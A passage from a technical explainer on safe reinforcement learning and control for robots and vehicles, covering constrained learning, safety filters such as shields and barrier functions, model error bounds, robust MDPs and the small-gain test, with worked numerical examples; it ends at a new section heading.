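Suppose a warehouse robot's return at speed x km/h is −(x − 4)², which is highest at 4 km/h. Its expected number of near misses per shift is x, and the limit is 2. With a penalty of λ per near miss, the best speed is 4 − λ/2, so the robot meets the limit only if λ is at least 4.

If the penalty weight starts at 0 and the step size η is 0.5, the robot drives at 4 km/h, then 3.5, then 3.1, then 2.8. After ten updates it is still driving at 2.1 km/h and has broken the limit in every round. With a larger step size of η = 3, the robot alternates between breaking the limit and driving more slowly than it needs to. The penalty weight jumps from 0 to 6, which slows the robot to 1 km/h, and then drops to 3, which lets it speed up to 2.5 km/h.

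Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point for the general case: violations during training are inevitable if the multiplier starts below its final value. Starting the multiplier too high avoids violations in this example, but the robot then works more slowly than it needs to. Geibel and Wysotzki's weighting algorithm approaches the limit from the cautious side, since it begins by minimising risk alone.

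In practice, a learner can also break the limit because it estimates the cost from a limited number of runs and tries random actions to learn. Even a fully trained policy only has to meet the limit on average, so individual runs can still far exceed it.

#### Updates that stay within the limit

Mestres and colleagues want training to be *anytime* safe, meaning that a user can stop it at any point and have a policy that meets the limit. Their method, RL-SGF, restricts each update instead of waiting for a price to adjust. Let G be the policy's expected cost minus the limit, so that a policy is safe if G ≤ 0. The method allows a change Δ in the policy's parameters only if

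αhG + ∇G·Δ + |Δ|²/(2h) ≤ 0

where ∇G is the gradient of G, and α and h are positive settings. The first two terms limit how quickly the policy can approach the boundary, and the last allows for curvature in G. If h is small enough, the new policy's G is at most (1 − αh) times the old one. With α = 1 and h = 0.5, for example, a policy that is 0.2 below the limit can move to 0.1 below it but no closer. Among the permitted changes, the method picks the one that most improves the return, with a penalty for large steps.

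Each update has the same form as a primal-dual step, but the method recalculates the multiplier from the current policy each time, so the user doesn't have to choose a starting value for it. The method needs a starting policy that is safe or nearly so, and it has to estimate G and its gradient. Mestres and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough for the next policy to be safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

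They tested the method on two simulated robots that had to reach a target among five obstacles. One could move in any direction and started with a safe, hand-designed policy. The other had to steer and started with random parameters, which were usually unsafe. The table gives the share of policies during training that met the limit, followed by the average return over the last 100 updates.

| Robot | Primal-dual, λ starts at 0 | Primal-dual, λ starts at 4 | CPO | RL-SGF |
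|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in any direction | 26.68%, −53.0 | 85.37%, −55.5 | 99.88%, −41.3 | 99.96%, −40.0 |
| Has to steer | 2.17%, −60.5 | 83.28%, −60.7 | 99.72%, −61.5 | 99.83%, −48.0 |

CPO (2017) also restricts each update and was almost as safe as RL-SGF. RL-SGF's clearest advantage over CPO is the steering robot's higher return. The comparison with the primal-dual method used only one step size, so better tuning might narrow the gap between that method and RL-SGF.

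"Safe" is also a weak label in this experiment because it refers to the average cost. Under Mestres and colleagues' cost formula, a policy that meets the limit could still collide in up to about half of the 50-step runs for the first robot. For the steering robot, the same formula gives a bound above 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Actual collision rates may have been far lower, but the percentages in the table don't measure them.

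### Filtering the actions

A safety filter changes the policy's proposed action only when that action is unsafe. *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues) describes the general principle as choosing the safe action closest to the proposed one. Because the filter is separate from the policy, an engineer can attach it to almost any learner.

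The filter has to keep the system in an *invariant set*, a set of allowed states in which suitable actions can keep the system for ever. Checking only that the next state is allowed isn't enough. A car travelling at 10 m/s one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

#### A braking filter

Suppose a car is 12 m from a wall and travelling at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the controller chooses an acceleration every 0.1 s. At speed v the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the invariant set contains every state with at least that much distance left. The learned policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s².

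After one step of this, the car would be travelling at 10.2 m/s with 10.99 m left. It would need 10.4 m to stop, so the filter accepts the proposal. After a second step, the car would be at 10.4 m/s with 9.96 m left and would need 10.8 m, so the filter rejects the proposal. If the filter replaces the proposal with full braking, the car stops about 0.6 m from the wall. If the filter makes the smallest possible change, the car brakes at only 2.1 m/s² for that step, but must then brake fully until it stops right at the wall.

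Suppose the real brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet. After the first step the car needs 13.0 m to stop but has only 10.99 m, so it crashes at about 4 m/s despite the filter. The car could not have stopped in time even from the start, when it needed 12.5 m and had 12 m. But braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed to 2 m/s, so the filter made the crash worse by accepting the first step.

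A filter that assumed braking of 4 m/s² would have found no safe action at the start. This is a common problem with filters, and engineers have to decide in advance what the system should do when it occurs. For the car, the obvious fallback is to brake as hard as possible. If the brakes can actually deliver 5 m/s², a filter that assumes 4 makes the car start braking 12.5 m from the wall when 10 m would be enough. The more pessimistic the model, the more often the filter interferes with a safe policy.

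### Four ways to build a filter

For the car, a short formula describes the invariant set. Most machines are more complicated, and engineers have developed several ways to find such a set or avoid computing it in full.

#### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that enforces a logical specification. A program computes the shield by treating the controller and its surroundings as opponents in a game. The controller picks an action, and then the surroundings pick any outcome that the model allows.

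Suppose a robot has to reach its charger before its battery is empty. Each move changes its distance from the charger by one and uses one or two units of charge, depending on the floor.

1. The engineer lists every combination of distance, charge and automaton state.
2. The program marks the combinations in which the automaton has reached "failed".
3. It then marks every combination from which each available action could lead to a marked one. At distance 1 with one unit of charge, for instance, the last move may need two units.
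4. It repeats the previous step until it finds nothing new to mark. At distance 2 with three units, the robot may arrive at distance 1 with one unit, so the program marks this combination in the second round.
5. In operation, the shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are unmarked.

The unmarked combinations are those with at least two units of charge for each move needed to reach the charger. At distance 3 with seven units, the shield lets the robot move toward the charger but not away from it, because moving away could leave it at distance 4 with five units when it needs eight. With ten units, the robot can move in either direction.

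The program requires a list of the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The specification then holds for every outcome in the model. The shield is cautious, however, because it allows for two units per move even if the floor is bad once in a million moves. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the game requires a model of the whole environment, which a learner in an unfamiliar place doesn't have.

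The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable has 20 values, two variables give 400 combinations and six give 64 million, before multiplying by the number of automaton states.

#### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* B is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter allows an action only if B doesn't fall too quickly. Lederer and colleagues give the condition for a system that moves in steps:

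B(x') − B(x) ≥ −α(B(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In continuous time, the left side is the rate of change of B. A simple choice is α(B) = aB, with a between 0 and 1, which means that B can lose at most a fraction a of its value in one step. It can therefore approach zero but never become negative.

For the car, let B be the distance left minus the distance needed to stop. At the start B = 12 − 10 = 2 m, and the proposed acceleration would reduce it to 0.59 m. With a = 1 the filter accepts this, as before. With a = 0.5 it requires B to be at least 1 m after the step, so the car can hold its speed but not accelerate. With a = 0.2 the car has to brake at about 3 m/s² straight away. A small a makes the car slow down gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment, but also makes the filter intervene in states that are still safe.

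The engineer has to know the dynamics and find a suitable B. If every state where B isn't negative has an available action that satisfies the condition, and the model is exact, the system stays in the safe set forever. The distance to the wall wouldn't be a suitable B, because a fast car could reach a state where B is still positive but no amount of braking satisfies the condition.

Checking the condition in operation usually takes little computation, even with many variables, so most of the effort goes into finding B beforehand. For simple machines, an engineer can derive B by hand. *Sum-of-squares* optimisation searches for a polynomial B and proves that it works, but the calculation grows quickly with the number of state variables. A degree-four certificate involves a matrix with 15 rows for four state variables and 231 for twenty. Neural networks can represent B for larger systems, but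 someone then has to verify that the trained network satisfies the condition everywhere.

#### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the largest invariant set instead of relying on the engineer to guess one. Let l(x) be the margin to the nearest forbidden state, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin over the rest of the run, if the controller acts as well as it can and the disturbances are as bad as they can be. It satisfies

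V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

The program starts with V = l on a grid of states and applies this formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. In continuous time the formula becomes a partial differential equation, the *Hamilton–Jacobi equation*, which gives the method its name. States with V ≥ 0 form the safe set. The filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged inside this set and, at the boundary, replaces them with the action that maximises V.

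The car's smallest margin under full braking is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop, so V equals the barrier function B above. This match is expected because barrier functions, as Lederer and colleagues describe them, are a way to represent a value function without a grid, using a formula with adjustable parameters.

The engineer has to know the dynamics and a bound on the disturbances. Apart from errors due to the grid, the method then guarantees safety against every disturbance within the bound, and no other method with the same guarantee can allow a larger set of states. But the grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values, four need 100 million, and six need a trillion, which would take up about 8 terabytes.

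#### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* doesn't compute the whole invariant set. It only checks, at each step, whether a safe plan exists from the current state:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan that begins as close as possible to this action, stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still.
3. The machine carries out the first action of the plan, and the filter stores the rest as a backup.
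4. At the next step the filter searches again. If it finds nothing, the machine follows the stored backup.

The braking filter above is a simple example whose only backup is full braking. If the filter finds a safe plan at the start and the model is exact, the machine always has a safe action, because the rest of a safe plan is also safe.

This method needs a model, a small set of final states that are known to be safe, and enough computing power to search for a plan at every step. The computation grows with the number of variables and the length of the plan, but it doesn't have to grow exponentially, because the method doesn't use a grid. The search has to finish on time, and Lederer and colleagues note that this can rule the method out for machines that need very fast decisions.

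Shortening the plan saves time but makes the filter more cautious. If the car's filter plans only ten steps (one second) ahead and every plan has to end at a standstill, the car can never exceed 5 m/s, however far away the wall is.

### When the outcome is uncertain

If random disturbances have no upper limit, no action is completely safe. Lederer and colleagues therefore limit the probability of leaving the safe set. They first train a backup policy whose only aim is to avoid danger, and learn its expected future safety cost V from each state. States with V below a threshold T count as safe. The filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

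(1/β) ln E[e^(βV(x'))] ≤ ξ

This is the entropic risk measure again, now for a cost. The parameter β sets how risk-averse the filter is, and ξ is a limit below T. The probability that the next state lies outside the safe set is then at most e^(−β(T − ξ)). This bound holds because e^(β(V − T)) is always positive and exceeds 1 whenever V exceeds T, so its average can't be smaller than the probability that V exceeds T.

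Suppose that T = 5 and that, under the safest available action, V in the next state is roughly normal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The left side of the condition is then 2 + β/2. With β = 3 it is 3.5, which guarantees that the probability of V exceeding T is at most 1.1%. The true probability is about 0.13%. With β = 6 the left side reaches 5, so even the safest action fails the condition for every ξ below T, and the more risk-averse filter has no action left to choose. Lederer and colleagues compare this to "neurotic breakdown", an established term in risk-sensitive control for a controller too risk-averse to act.

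They illustrate the method with a simulated vehicle, a target and a round obstacle. The policy trained only to reach the target drives through the obstacle from many starting points, while the backup policy drives away from the obstacle and ignores the target. In their toy example with an uncertain model, the filter keeps a larger distance only in the direction the uncertainty affects, and lets the vehicle come arbitrarily close in the other direction.

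The guarantee for unbounded noise covers one step at a time. With a 1.1% chance of failure per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 steps is only about 33%. If the disturbances have a known bound, Lederer and colleagues can guarantee safety for all time with a stated probability, but this requires a larger safety margin. In both cases, they assume the engineer already has a probability distribution over possible dynamics.

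#### Estimating risk from experience

Mitta and colleagues let the learner build that distribution as it acts. Their robot sees only the states within a few steps of itself and can tell which are unsafe. For each action, it counts how often each outcome has occurred. From these counts, it calculates the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next m steps if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as it can.

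The method also accounts for how little data the robot may have. Suppose an action can end safely or unsafely, and the robot starts by assuming one imaginary observation of each. After eight safe outcomes, the estimated risk is 10% with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. After 98 safe outcomes, both are about 1%. *Cantelli's inequality*, which holds for any distribution, implies with at least 90% confidence that the true risk is no more than three standard deviations above the estimate. This upper bound is 37% after eight outcomes and 4% after 98, so a robot that accepts at most a 5% risk would reject the action in the first case and accept it in the second.

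This makes the robot cautious when it knows little. However, the robot can improve its estimate for an action only by trying it, so a pessimistic starting assumption can permanently rule out a harmless action. An optimistic one lets the robot take dangerous actions before it has learned that they are dangerous.

#### Learning a safe set

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate a set of safe states, called a *probabilistic controlled invariant set*. From every state in the set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

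To find such a set, the program starts with all allowed states and calculates the highest achievable probability of staying among them for N steps. It removes the states where this probability is below 1 − ε, then repeats the calculation on the remaining states, because removing some states can lower the probability for others. The method resembles the game used to compute a shield, but it uses probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. Because the true probabilities are unknown, the program uses pessimistic estimates, which are lower where data are scarce.

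A set may look safe partly by chance when it is judged on the data that produced it. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one data set to propose a safe set and an independent one to certify it. The shield uses the new set only if the set is certified. More data from the learner's own runs isn't enough for certification, because those runs depend on the earlier data.

The shield was tested on a modified version of MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car was unsafe if it went too far in either direction or too fast. Two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, each trained 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it.

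| Algorithm | Shield | Runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | no | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN | yes | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | no | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA | yes | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield eliminated violations during training, which constrained training often fails to do. Its effect on performance is less clear. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shielded SARSA learner reached the goal less often because the car needs a lot of momentum and the shield restricts fast movement near the edge of the safe set. It is plausible that the shield was too cautious, but a drop from 23 to 20 successes in 30 runs could easily be chance, and so could the improvement for DQN.

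The experiment also doesn't test the full guarantee. The simulated car moves without randomness, and Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the size of the confidence margin for the implementation. Their theorem subtracts an allowance for the coarseness of the grid. With the experiment's 108 features and grid spacing, this allowance would be well above 1 and exclude every state, so the shield in the experiment must have been less cautious than the theorem requires.

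The grid had 200 positions and 30 speeds, or 6,000 points. A system with two position variables and two speed variables would need 36 million points at the same resolution. The shield also works only inside the safe set. If the system leaves that set, the method ends or resets the run, which is easy in a simulation but not for a real car moving at 10 m/s.

### Learning when to intervene

In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) train an emergency controller alongside the regular one. The regular controller chooses an action that affects the cost of the task, and the emergency controller chooses a second action that affects safety. For large n, the probability that the system is still safe after n steps is roughly proportional to Λⁿ for some number Λ. If Λ is 0.99, the probability falls by about 63% every 100 steps,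 and if Λ is 1, the system can stay safe for ever.

The emergency controller maximises Λ assuming that the regular controller does whatever is worst for safety, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions. The regular controller minimises the average cost of the task, using transition probabilities adjusted to describe runs that stay safe. Both learn from the same experience, but the emergency controller learns faster so that the regular one can adapt to a nearly fixed safety rule.

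In one task, a robot in a 5 × 5 grid world had to get around a wall of three hazardous squares. The emergency controller could choose between a normal mode and a shielded mode, in which the robot stayed put if its next move would take it into a hazard. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.7 in normal mode and 0.6 in shielded mode, so protection made it slower. In the other task, based on the CarGoal environment from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, a car had to get past a barrier of eight hazards. Lin and colleagues reduced this task to 169 safe states and one unsafe state.

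They trained each method with 100 random seeds, for 150,000 steps in the grid world and 300,000 in CarGoal. The policies their own method learned had a violation probability of exactly zero in both tasks. Two earlier methods for state-by-state safety, RCRL and RESPO, had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often, even though both had access to the same shielded mode.

The shielded mode is perfectly safe by design, which makes a probability of exactly zero less surprising. The learner only had to learn to choose this mode where the normal mode could lead to a hazard. The result shows that it did so reliably, but not that it could have devised a safe manoeuvre itself. The zero also applies only to the finished policies. During training, the method chose its emergency action at random 10% of the time, so it could still enter hazards. The theory also requires that the robot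 can get from any safe state to any other, whatever the policy. This isn't true of CarGoal, so the proof doesn't cover the result there.

### Policies that lean on the filter

A policy trained with a filter may never learn which of its actions are dangerous. The car's policy, for example, could propose acceleration at every step while the filter applied the brakes. The car would never hit the wall in training, so the policy would not learn to slow down. If the filter later failed, or an engineer moved the policy to a car without one, the car would drive into the wall.

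If the learner records the action it proposed together with the outcome of the filtered action, it will learn that accelerating near a wall leads to a smooth stop. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this error by recording the action the car carried out. But the learner then has no experience of the rejected action, so its estimate of that action's value may be badly wrong.

Lin and colleagues' grid world has no separate penalty for the shielded mode. A blocked move uses up one step, the same as any other delay, which gives the robot little incentive to keep away from the hazards. Neither Lin's group nor Hashimoto's reports how its policies would behave without protection.

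One remedy is to combine the two routes by training the policy under a limit on the expected number of times the filter intervenes. The policy will probably exceed this limit early in training, as constrained learners tend to do, but the filter still prevents the dangerous actions. If the intervention rate stays high after training, the policy still relies on the filter.

### Errors in perception

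A filter acts on the measured state, which may differ from the real one. If the braking car's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 1 m, the filter still accepts the first step, but the car then has 9.99 m to stop instead of 10.99 m. It needs 10.4 m, so it hits the wall at about 2 m/s even with perfect brakes. A measurement that is 0.1 s old causes the same error at this speed.

If the engineer knows the largest possible error, the filter can subtract it from every measurement. With an allowance of 1 m, the filter rejects the first proposal and lets the car hold its speed but not accelerate. When errors are random, the filter can use probabilities instead. Mitta and colleagues note that their method could replace the label "unsafe" with the probability that a state is unsafe, to account for uncertain sensor readings.

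An allowance doesn't help if the sensor misses the wall, because there is no distance to subtract it from. The opposite error, detecting a wall that isn't there, makes the car brake for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. Independent sensors reduce both problems, as long as they don't fail in the same conditions. An engineer can also treat any area that the sensors can't see as occupied. A car that has a clear view of 45 m and can brake at 5 m/s² could then travel at no more than about 21 m/s, and would have to slow down whenever fog shortened the view.

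## Allowing for model error and unmodelled dynamics

The braking filter in the last section failed when the real brakes were weaker than the modelled ones. A model can be wrong because the learner had too little data, because the chosen family of functions can't represent the true dynamics, or because the model leaves out something that affects the next state. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes only the first of these problems.

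### Three sources of error

The tank from earlier, with a gain of k = 0.5 and a valve that responds at once, can illustrate a shortage of data. Suppose the engineer doesn't know how strongly the valve acts, and fits the model

x' = x − bu + w

to the tank's log. The true value of b is 1. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, reproduce a classical formula for the error of such an estimate. Here it implies a standard error of about 0.17 for b after 100 steps and 0.017 after 10,000.

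More data does not remove the error caused by an unsuitable family of functions. Air resistance on a car grows roughly with the square of its speed, but an engineer might model it as proportional to speed. The best fit to data spread evenly between 0 and 30 m/s then underestimates the resistance at 30 m/s by 25%. A million more measurements from the same range would leave that figure unchanged, but adding a squared term to the model would remove the error.

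Now suppose the tank's valve takes one step to respond and the engineer fits the same model as before. As data accumulate, the estimate of b settles at 0.67 and its standard error shrinks towards zero, so the engineer would conclude that the valve is a third weaker than it is. In the fitted model, the gain that removes the whole deviation in one step is 1/0.67 = 1.5, but the delayed tank is unstable at any gain of 1 or more. A larger neural network wouldn't help unless its inputs included the previous command as well as the current level and command.

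The kind of data can matter more than the amount. In this log the command is always half the level, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. If the engineer sent random commands for a while, the change in level would be clearly related to the previous command and unrelated to the current one.

### Learning a linear model

The theory is most complete for linear systems whose whole state the controller can measure. The simplest is x' = ax + w, with a between −1 and 1; the tank with k = 0.5 and no delay has a = 0.5. Tsiamis and colleagues show that the estimate of a is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of steps T is at least

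max{ T₀, c(1 − a²) log(1/δ) / ε² }

Here T₀ is a *burn-in time*, before which the data don't vary enough for a meaningful estimate, and c is a constant. Halving ε takes four times as much data, but reducing δ from 5% to 0.05% takes only about 2.5 times as much. Because of the factor 1 − a², systems that settle quickly are harder to learn. Estimating a = 0.5 takes about 38 times as much data as estimating a = 0.99 to the same accuracy, because disturbances in a slow system build up into large movements that stand out from the noise. The constants are large, so the formula is more useful for comparing systems than for planning an experiment.

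Small errors in a parameter often have little effect on performance. If the engineer chooses the tank's gain from an estimate of b and the true value is 10% higher, the variance of the level rises by only 1%. With a 20% error it rises by about 4%. This is the favourable case, in which the model has the right form and only the value of b is wrong.

### When no model in the family is right

Li and Yang (2024), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse learners whose family of functions doesn't contain the truth. They measure performance by *regret*, the total return that the learner gives up over K episodes compared with the best policy. If ζ is the error of the best available approximation, their bound on the regret grows roughly as

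√K + Kζ

multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the family and the length of an episode. Suppose ζ = 0.01 and ignore that factor. After 10,000 episodes both terms are 100. After a million, the first is 1,000 and the second 10,000. The bound on regret per episode therefore approaches 0.01 instead of zero.

Earlier results of this type for general families of functions required the approximation to be good in every state. Li and Yang require it to be good only on average over the states that each policy visits. Their condition bounds the averages of the error's powers up to the fourth, so it still limits how often large errors occur. With ζ = 0.1, for example, an error of 1 can occur in at most one step in 10,000 under any policy. With 100-step episodes, there could still be one such error every 100 episodes. An operator who cares about the average return may accept this, but not if the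 error occurs in a state next to a cliff.

The guarantee also depends on what the family approximates. Li and Yang cite an earlier result in which a small error in the value function made the data requirement grow exponentially. Their value-based method avoids this by requiring the family to approximate the result of every planning step, a stronger condition than approximating only the best policy's values.

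Engineers rarely know ζ. Li and Yang start with a guess of 1 and halve it at each stage, running four times as many episodes each time (1, 4, 16, 64 and so on). While the guess is above the true error, the estimated return should change little from one stage to the next. If it changes by more than a calculated threshold, the learner stops and uses the policy from the previous stage. The regret bound then has the same order as it would if ζ were known from the start.

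### How optimisation finds the errors

A model that is accurate on average can still lead a planner to choose poor actions. The planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, and these are disproportionately ones whose return the model overestimates.

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the learner's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is then 0.15 on average. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state to update the current one, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states. With γ = 0.99 and fresh errors of this size at every step, it would accumulate to about 15. A common remedy is to train two estimates and either choose the action with one and evaluate it with the other, or use the lower of the two.

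Planning with a learned model has a similar problem, *model exploitation*. *REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022) describes how a policy can score very well in the model by moving into regions that the model represents badly, and then perform poorly in the real system. For example, if a model of a car underestimates skidding on one bend, a planner that minimises travel time will favour that bend. Errors also compound, because a slightly wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next one, and after enough steps the simulated state may resemble nothing in the real world.

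Optimal control can be fragile even when no learning is involved. If a controller can measure the whole state of a linear system exactly, the standard continuous-time optimal controller stays stable as long as the actuator is more than half as strong as modelled, with no upper limit. John Doyle's 1978 paper showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

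His counterexample has two state variables, and the controller measures one of them. Let f be the controller gain and g the estimator gain. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than modelled by more than a fraction 1/(fg). This margin is 1% when both gains are 10 and 0.01% when both are 100. The gains rise as the designer penalises deviations more heavily or assumes stronger disturbances, so the margin can be arbitrarily small. The unstable system in Venkataraman and Seiler's experiments, described earlier, is of this kind.

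### What a small model error can cost

The *simulation lemma* limits the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in the real system. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward and ε_T the largest *L1 error* in the transition probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all possible next states. Then

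|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

where V is the true value and V̂ the value in the model. With γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.01, the right side is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. The highest possible value is 100, so the bound allows an error of half the scale, even though the model misplaces only half a percentage point of probability at each step.

If the model moves 0.005 of the probability from the best state, worth 100, to the worst, worth 0, the value changes by about 0.5 per step. The discounted total over all steps is about 100 times as large, or about 50, which is where the number comes from.

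The calculation counts some of the error more than once, because probability that has already gone to the wrong place can't go wrong again. Lobel and Parr track how much of the two distributions still overlaps and obtain a smaller bound:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same numbers, this bound is 33.1, and no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. In the worst case, a machine earns 1 at every step, but the model gives it a 0.5% chance per step of falling permanently into a state that earns nothing. The machine's true value is 100, and its modelled value is 66.9. The loss from using the model's best policy in the real system is at most twice the value error, or about 66 here.

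Bounds this loose can't certify a particular controller. To guarantee a value error below 1 with γ = 0.99, the original lemma would need a transition error of about 0.0002. But the lemma does show what makes model errors expensive:

- **A long horizon.** With γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99, the same transition error costs at most 0.45 out of 10. Planning over a shorter horizon is therefore one way to limit the damage from a poor model.
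- **Errors in the dynamics.** A reward error of 0.01 per step costs at most 1 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the same L1 error in the transitions.
- **States with no way back.** If the machine can recover from any mishap, so that no two states differ in value by more than 5, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 2.5 instead of 49.5.

The lemma also requires the model to be accurate for every state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version, in which the error depends on the model's bias and on how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. This version supports the common practice of keeping the new policy close to the old one until there are fresh data, as a precaution against model exploitation.

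### The gap between training and deployment

A policy's results in deployment can differ from its results in training for reasons that call for different remedies. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) separates two of them. It measures how much value the policy loses at each step by not taking the best available action, according to the true values in deployment, and adds up these losses over an episode. The difference between this total and the average of the corresponding losses in training has an *extrinsic* part, caused by differences between the two environments, and an *intrinsic* part, which comes from the learning algorithm and its limited experience.

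Their bound on the extrinsic part is

L_s·H·W₀ + H²·L_s(L_p + 1)·W

where H is the number of steps in an episode, W₀ measures the difference between the starting states and W the difference between the dynamics. Both are *Wasserstein distances*, which measure how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If a real car always stops 2 m later than the simulated one, for example, the distance between the two distributions of stopping points is 2 m. L_s limits how sharply the value changes from state to state, and L_p how quickly a difference in dynamics spreads through the states. As in the simulation lemma, errors in the dynamics count with the square of the horizon.

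The bound on the intrinsic part has three terms. One depends on how much the policy changes during training, one on the complexity of the value functions, and one on the number of episodes. Only the last is certain to disappear with unlimited training. For 200-step episodes and 95% confidence, that term falls below the highest possible return only after about 1.7 million episodes, so this bound is also too loose to use as a forecast. The split is more useful than the numbers because it shows that more training can reduce the intrinsic gap but not the mismatch between a simulator and the machine.

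### Planning against a set of models

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single model with an *uncertainty set* of possible transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the problem as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the model in the set that gives it the lowest expected return. If the set has a suitable structure, ordinary dynamic programming works with one change:

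V(x) = max over u of min over P of E[r + γV(x')]

Here P ranges over the transition probabilities that the set allows for state x and action u.

Suppose a machine can run fast, earning 1 per step, or slowly, earning 0.8. If it breaks, it earns nothing from then on. The engineer's best estimate of the breakdown probability is 0.2% per step at high speed and 0.1% at low speed, but the uncertainty set allows up to 1% and 0.2%. With γ = 0.99, the best estimates give values of 83.5 for high speed and 72.8 for low speed, so an ordinary planner would choose high speed. The worst-case values are 50.3 and 66.8, so the robust planner chooses low speed.

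The program finds this by starting with V = 0 and applying the formula repeatedly. In the early rounds, fast looks better because a breakdown loses only the small value calculated so far. Once the value of a working machine exceeds about 25, slow is better from then on.

#### Rectangularity

The suitable structure is *rectangularity*. In an *(s, a)-rectangular* set, the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state and action separately. In an *s-rectangular* set, it chooses separately for each state but may link its choices for different actions in that state. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that, with an s-rectangular set, every policy has a value function that gives the worst case in all states at once. An optimal policy can then choose actions using only the current state, although it may have to randomise between them.

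Real uncertainty is often shared across states, so it is not rectangular. If a robot carries a payload of unknown mass, for example, the same mass affects its dynamics in every state. A rectangular set would let the payload be heavy whenever the robot brakes and light whenever it needs grip, even though its mass is fixed. A controller designed for that set may be much more cautious than necessary.

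Grand-Clément proves that without rectangularity, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the usual recursion, in which each round brings the values closer to the answer, doesn't exist for non-rectangular uncertainty sets.

The best policy may also need a memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a machine repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the designer doesn't know which is which. A policy that depends only on the current state can do no better than choose at random each time, which gives an expected return of 24.9 with γ = 0.99. A policy that tries one action at random and then sticks with whichever turns out to be right gets 49.3. A rectangular treatment generally gives up the benefit of learning about a fixed unknown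 while the machine runs, though the loss isn't always this large.

### The small-gain test

Robust planning requires a list of what might happen in each state. For errors such as an unmodelled delay or vibration, it is often easier to set an upper bound on the error at each frequency than to list its possible effects. The *small-gain test* then gives a condition under which the loop is stable for every error within those bounds, as long as the error can't grow indefinitely by itself.

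For the delayed tank, the test works as follows:

1. Treat what the valve does as the current command plus an error. With a one-step delay, the error is the previous command minus the current one.
2. Find the size of the error relative to the command for oscillations of each frequency. For slow oscillations it is close to zero, because successive commands are almost equal. For the fastest one, in which the command changes sign at every step, the error is twice the command.
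3. Find how strongly the nominal loop, the one without a delay, responds to the error with a new command. For the fastest oscillation, this factor is k/(2 − k), which is 0.33 for k = 0.5 and 1 for k = 1.
4. Multiply the two at each frequency. If the largest product is below 1, the disturbance shrinks on every trip around the loop.

In the tank, the product is largest at the fastest oscillation. It is 0.67 for k = 0.5, which passes, and 2 for k = 1, which fails. The engineer can calculate this before building anything, but only after considering that the valve might be slow.

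A loop that fails the test may still be stable. With k = 0.8 the product is 1.33, but the delayed tank is stable at any gain below 1. For a two-step delay and k = 0.5, the largest product is exactly 1, so the loop fails the test although it is stable. The test rejects some stable loops because it covers every error of a given size, including some with worse timing than a pure delay. Lowering the gain to pass the test makes the tank's level only modestly more variable. For a one-step delay, the test certifies gains up to 0.67. At that gain, the standard deviation of the level without a delay is 0.106 m, compared with 0.100 m for k = 1.

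### Tubes around a plan

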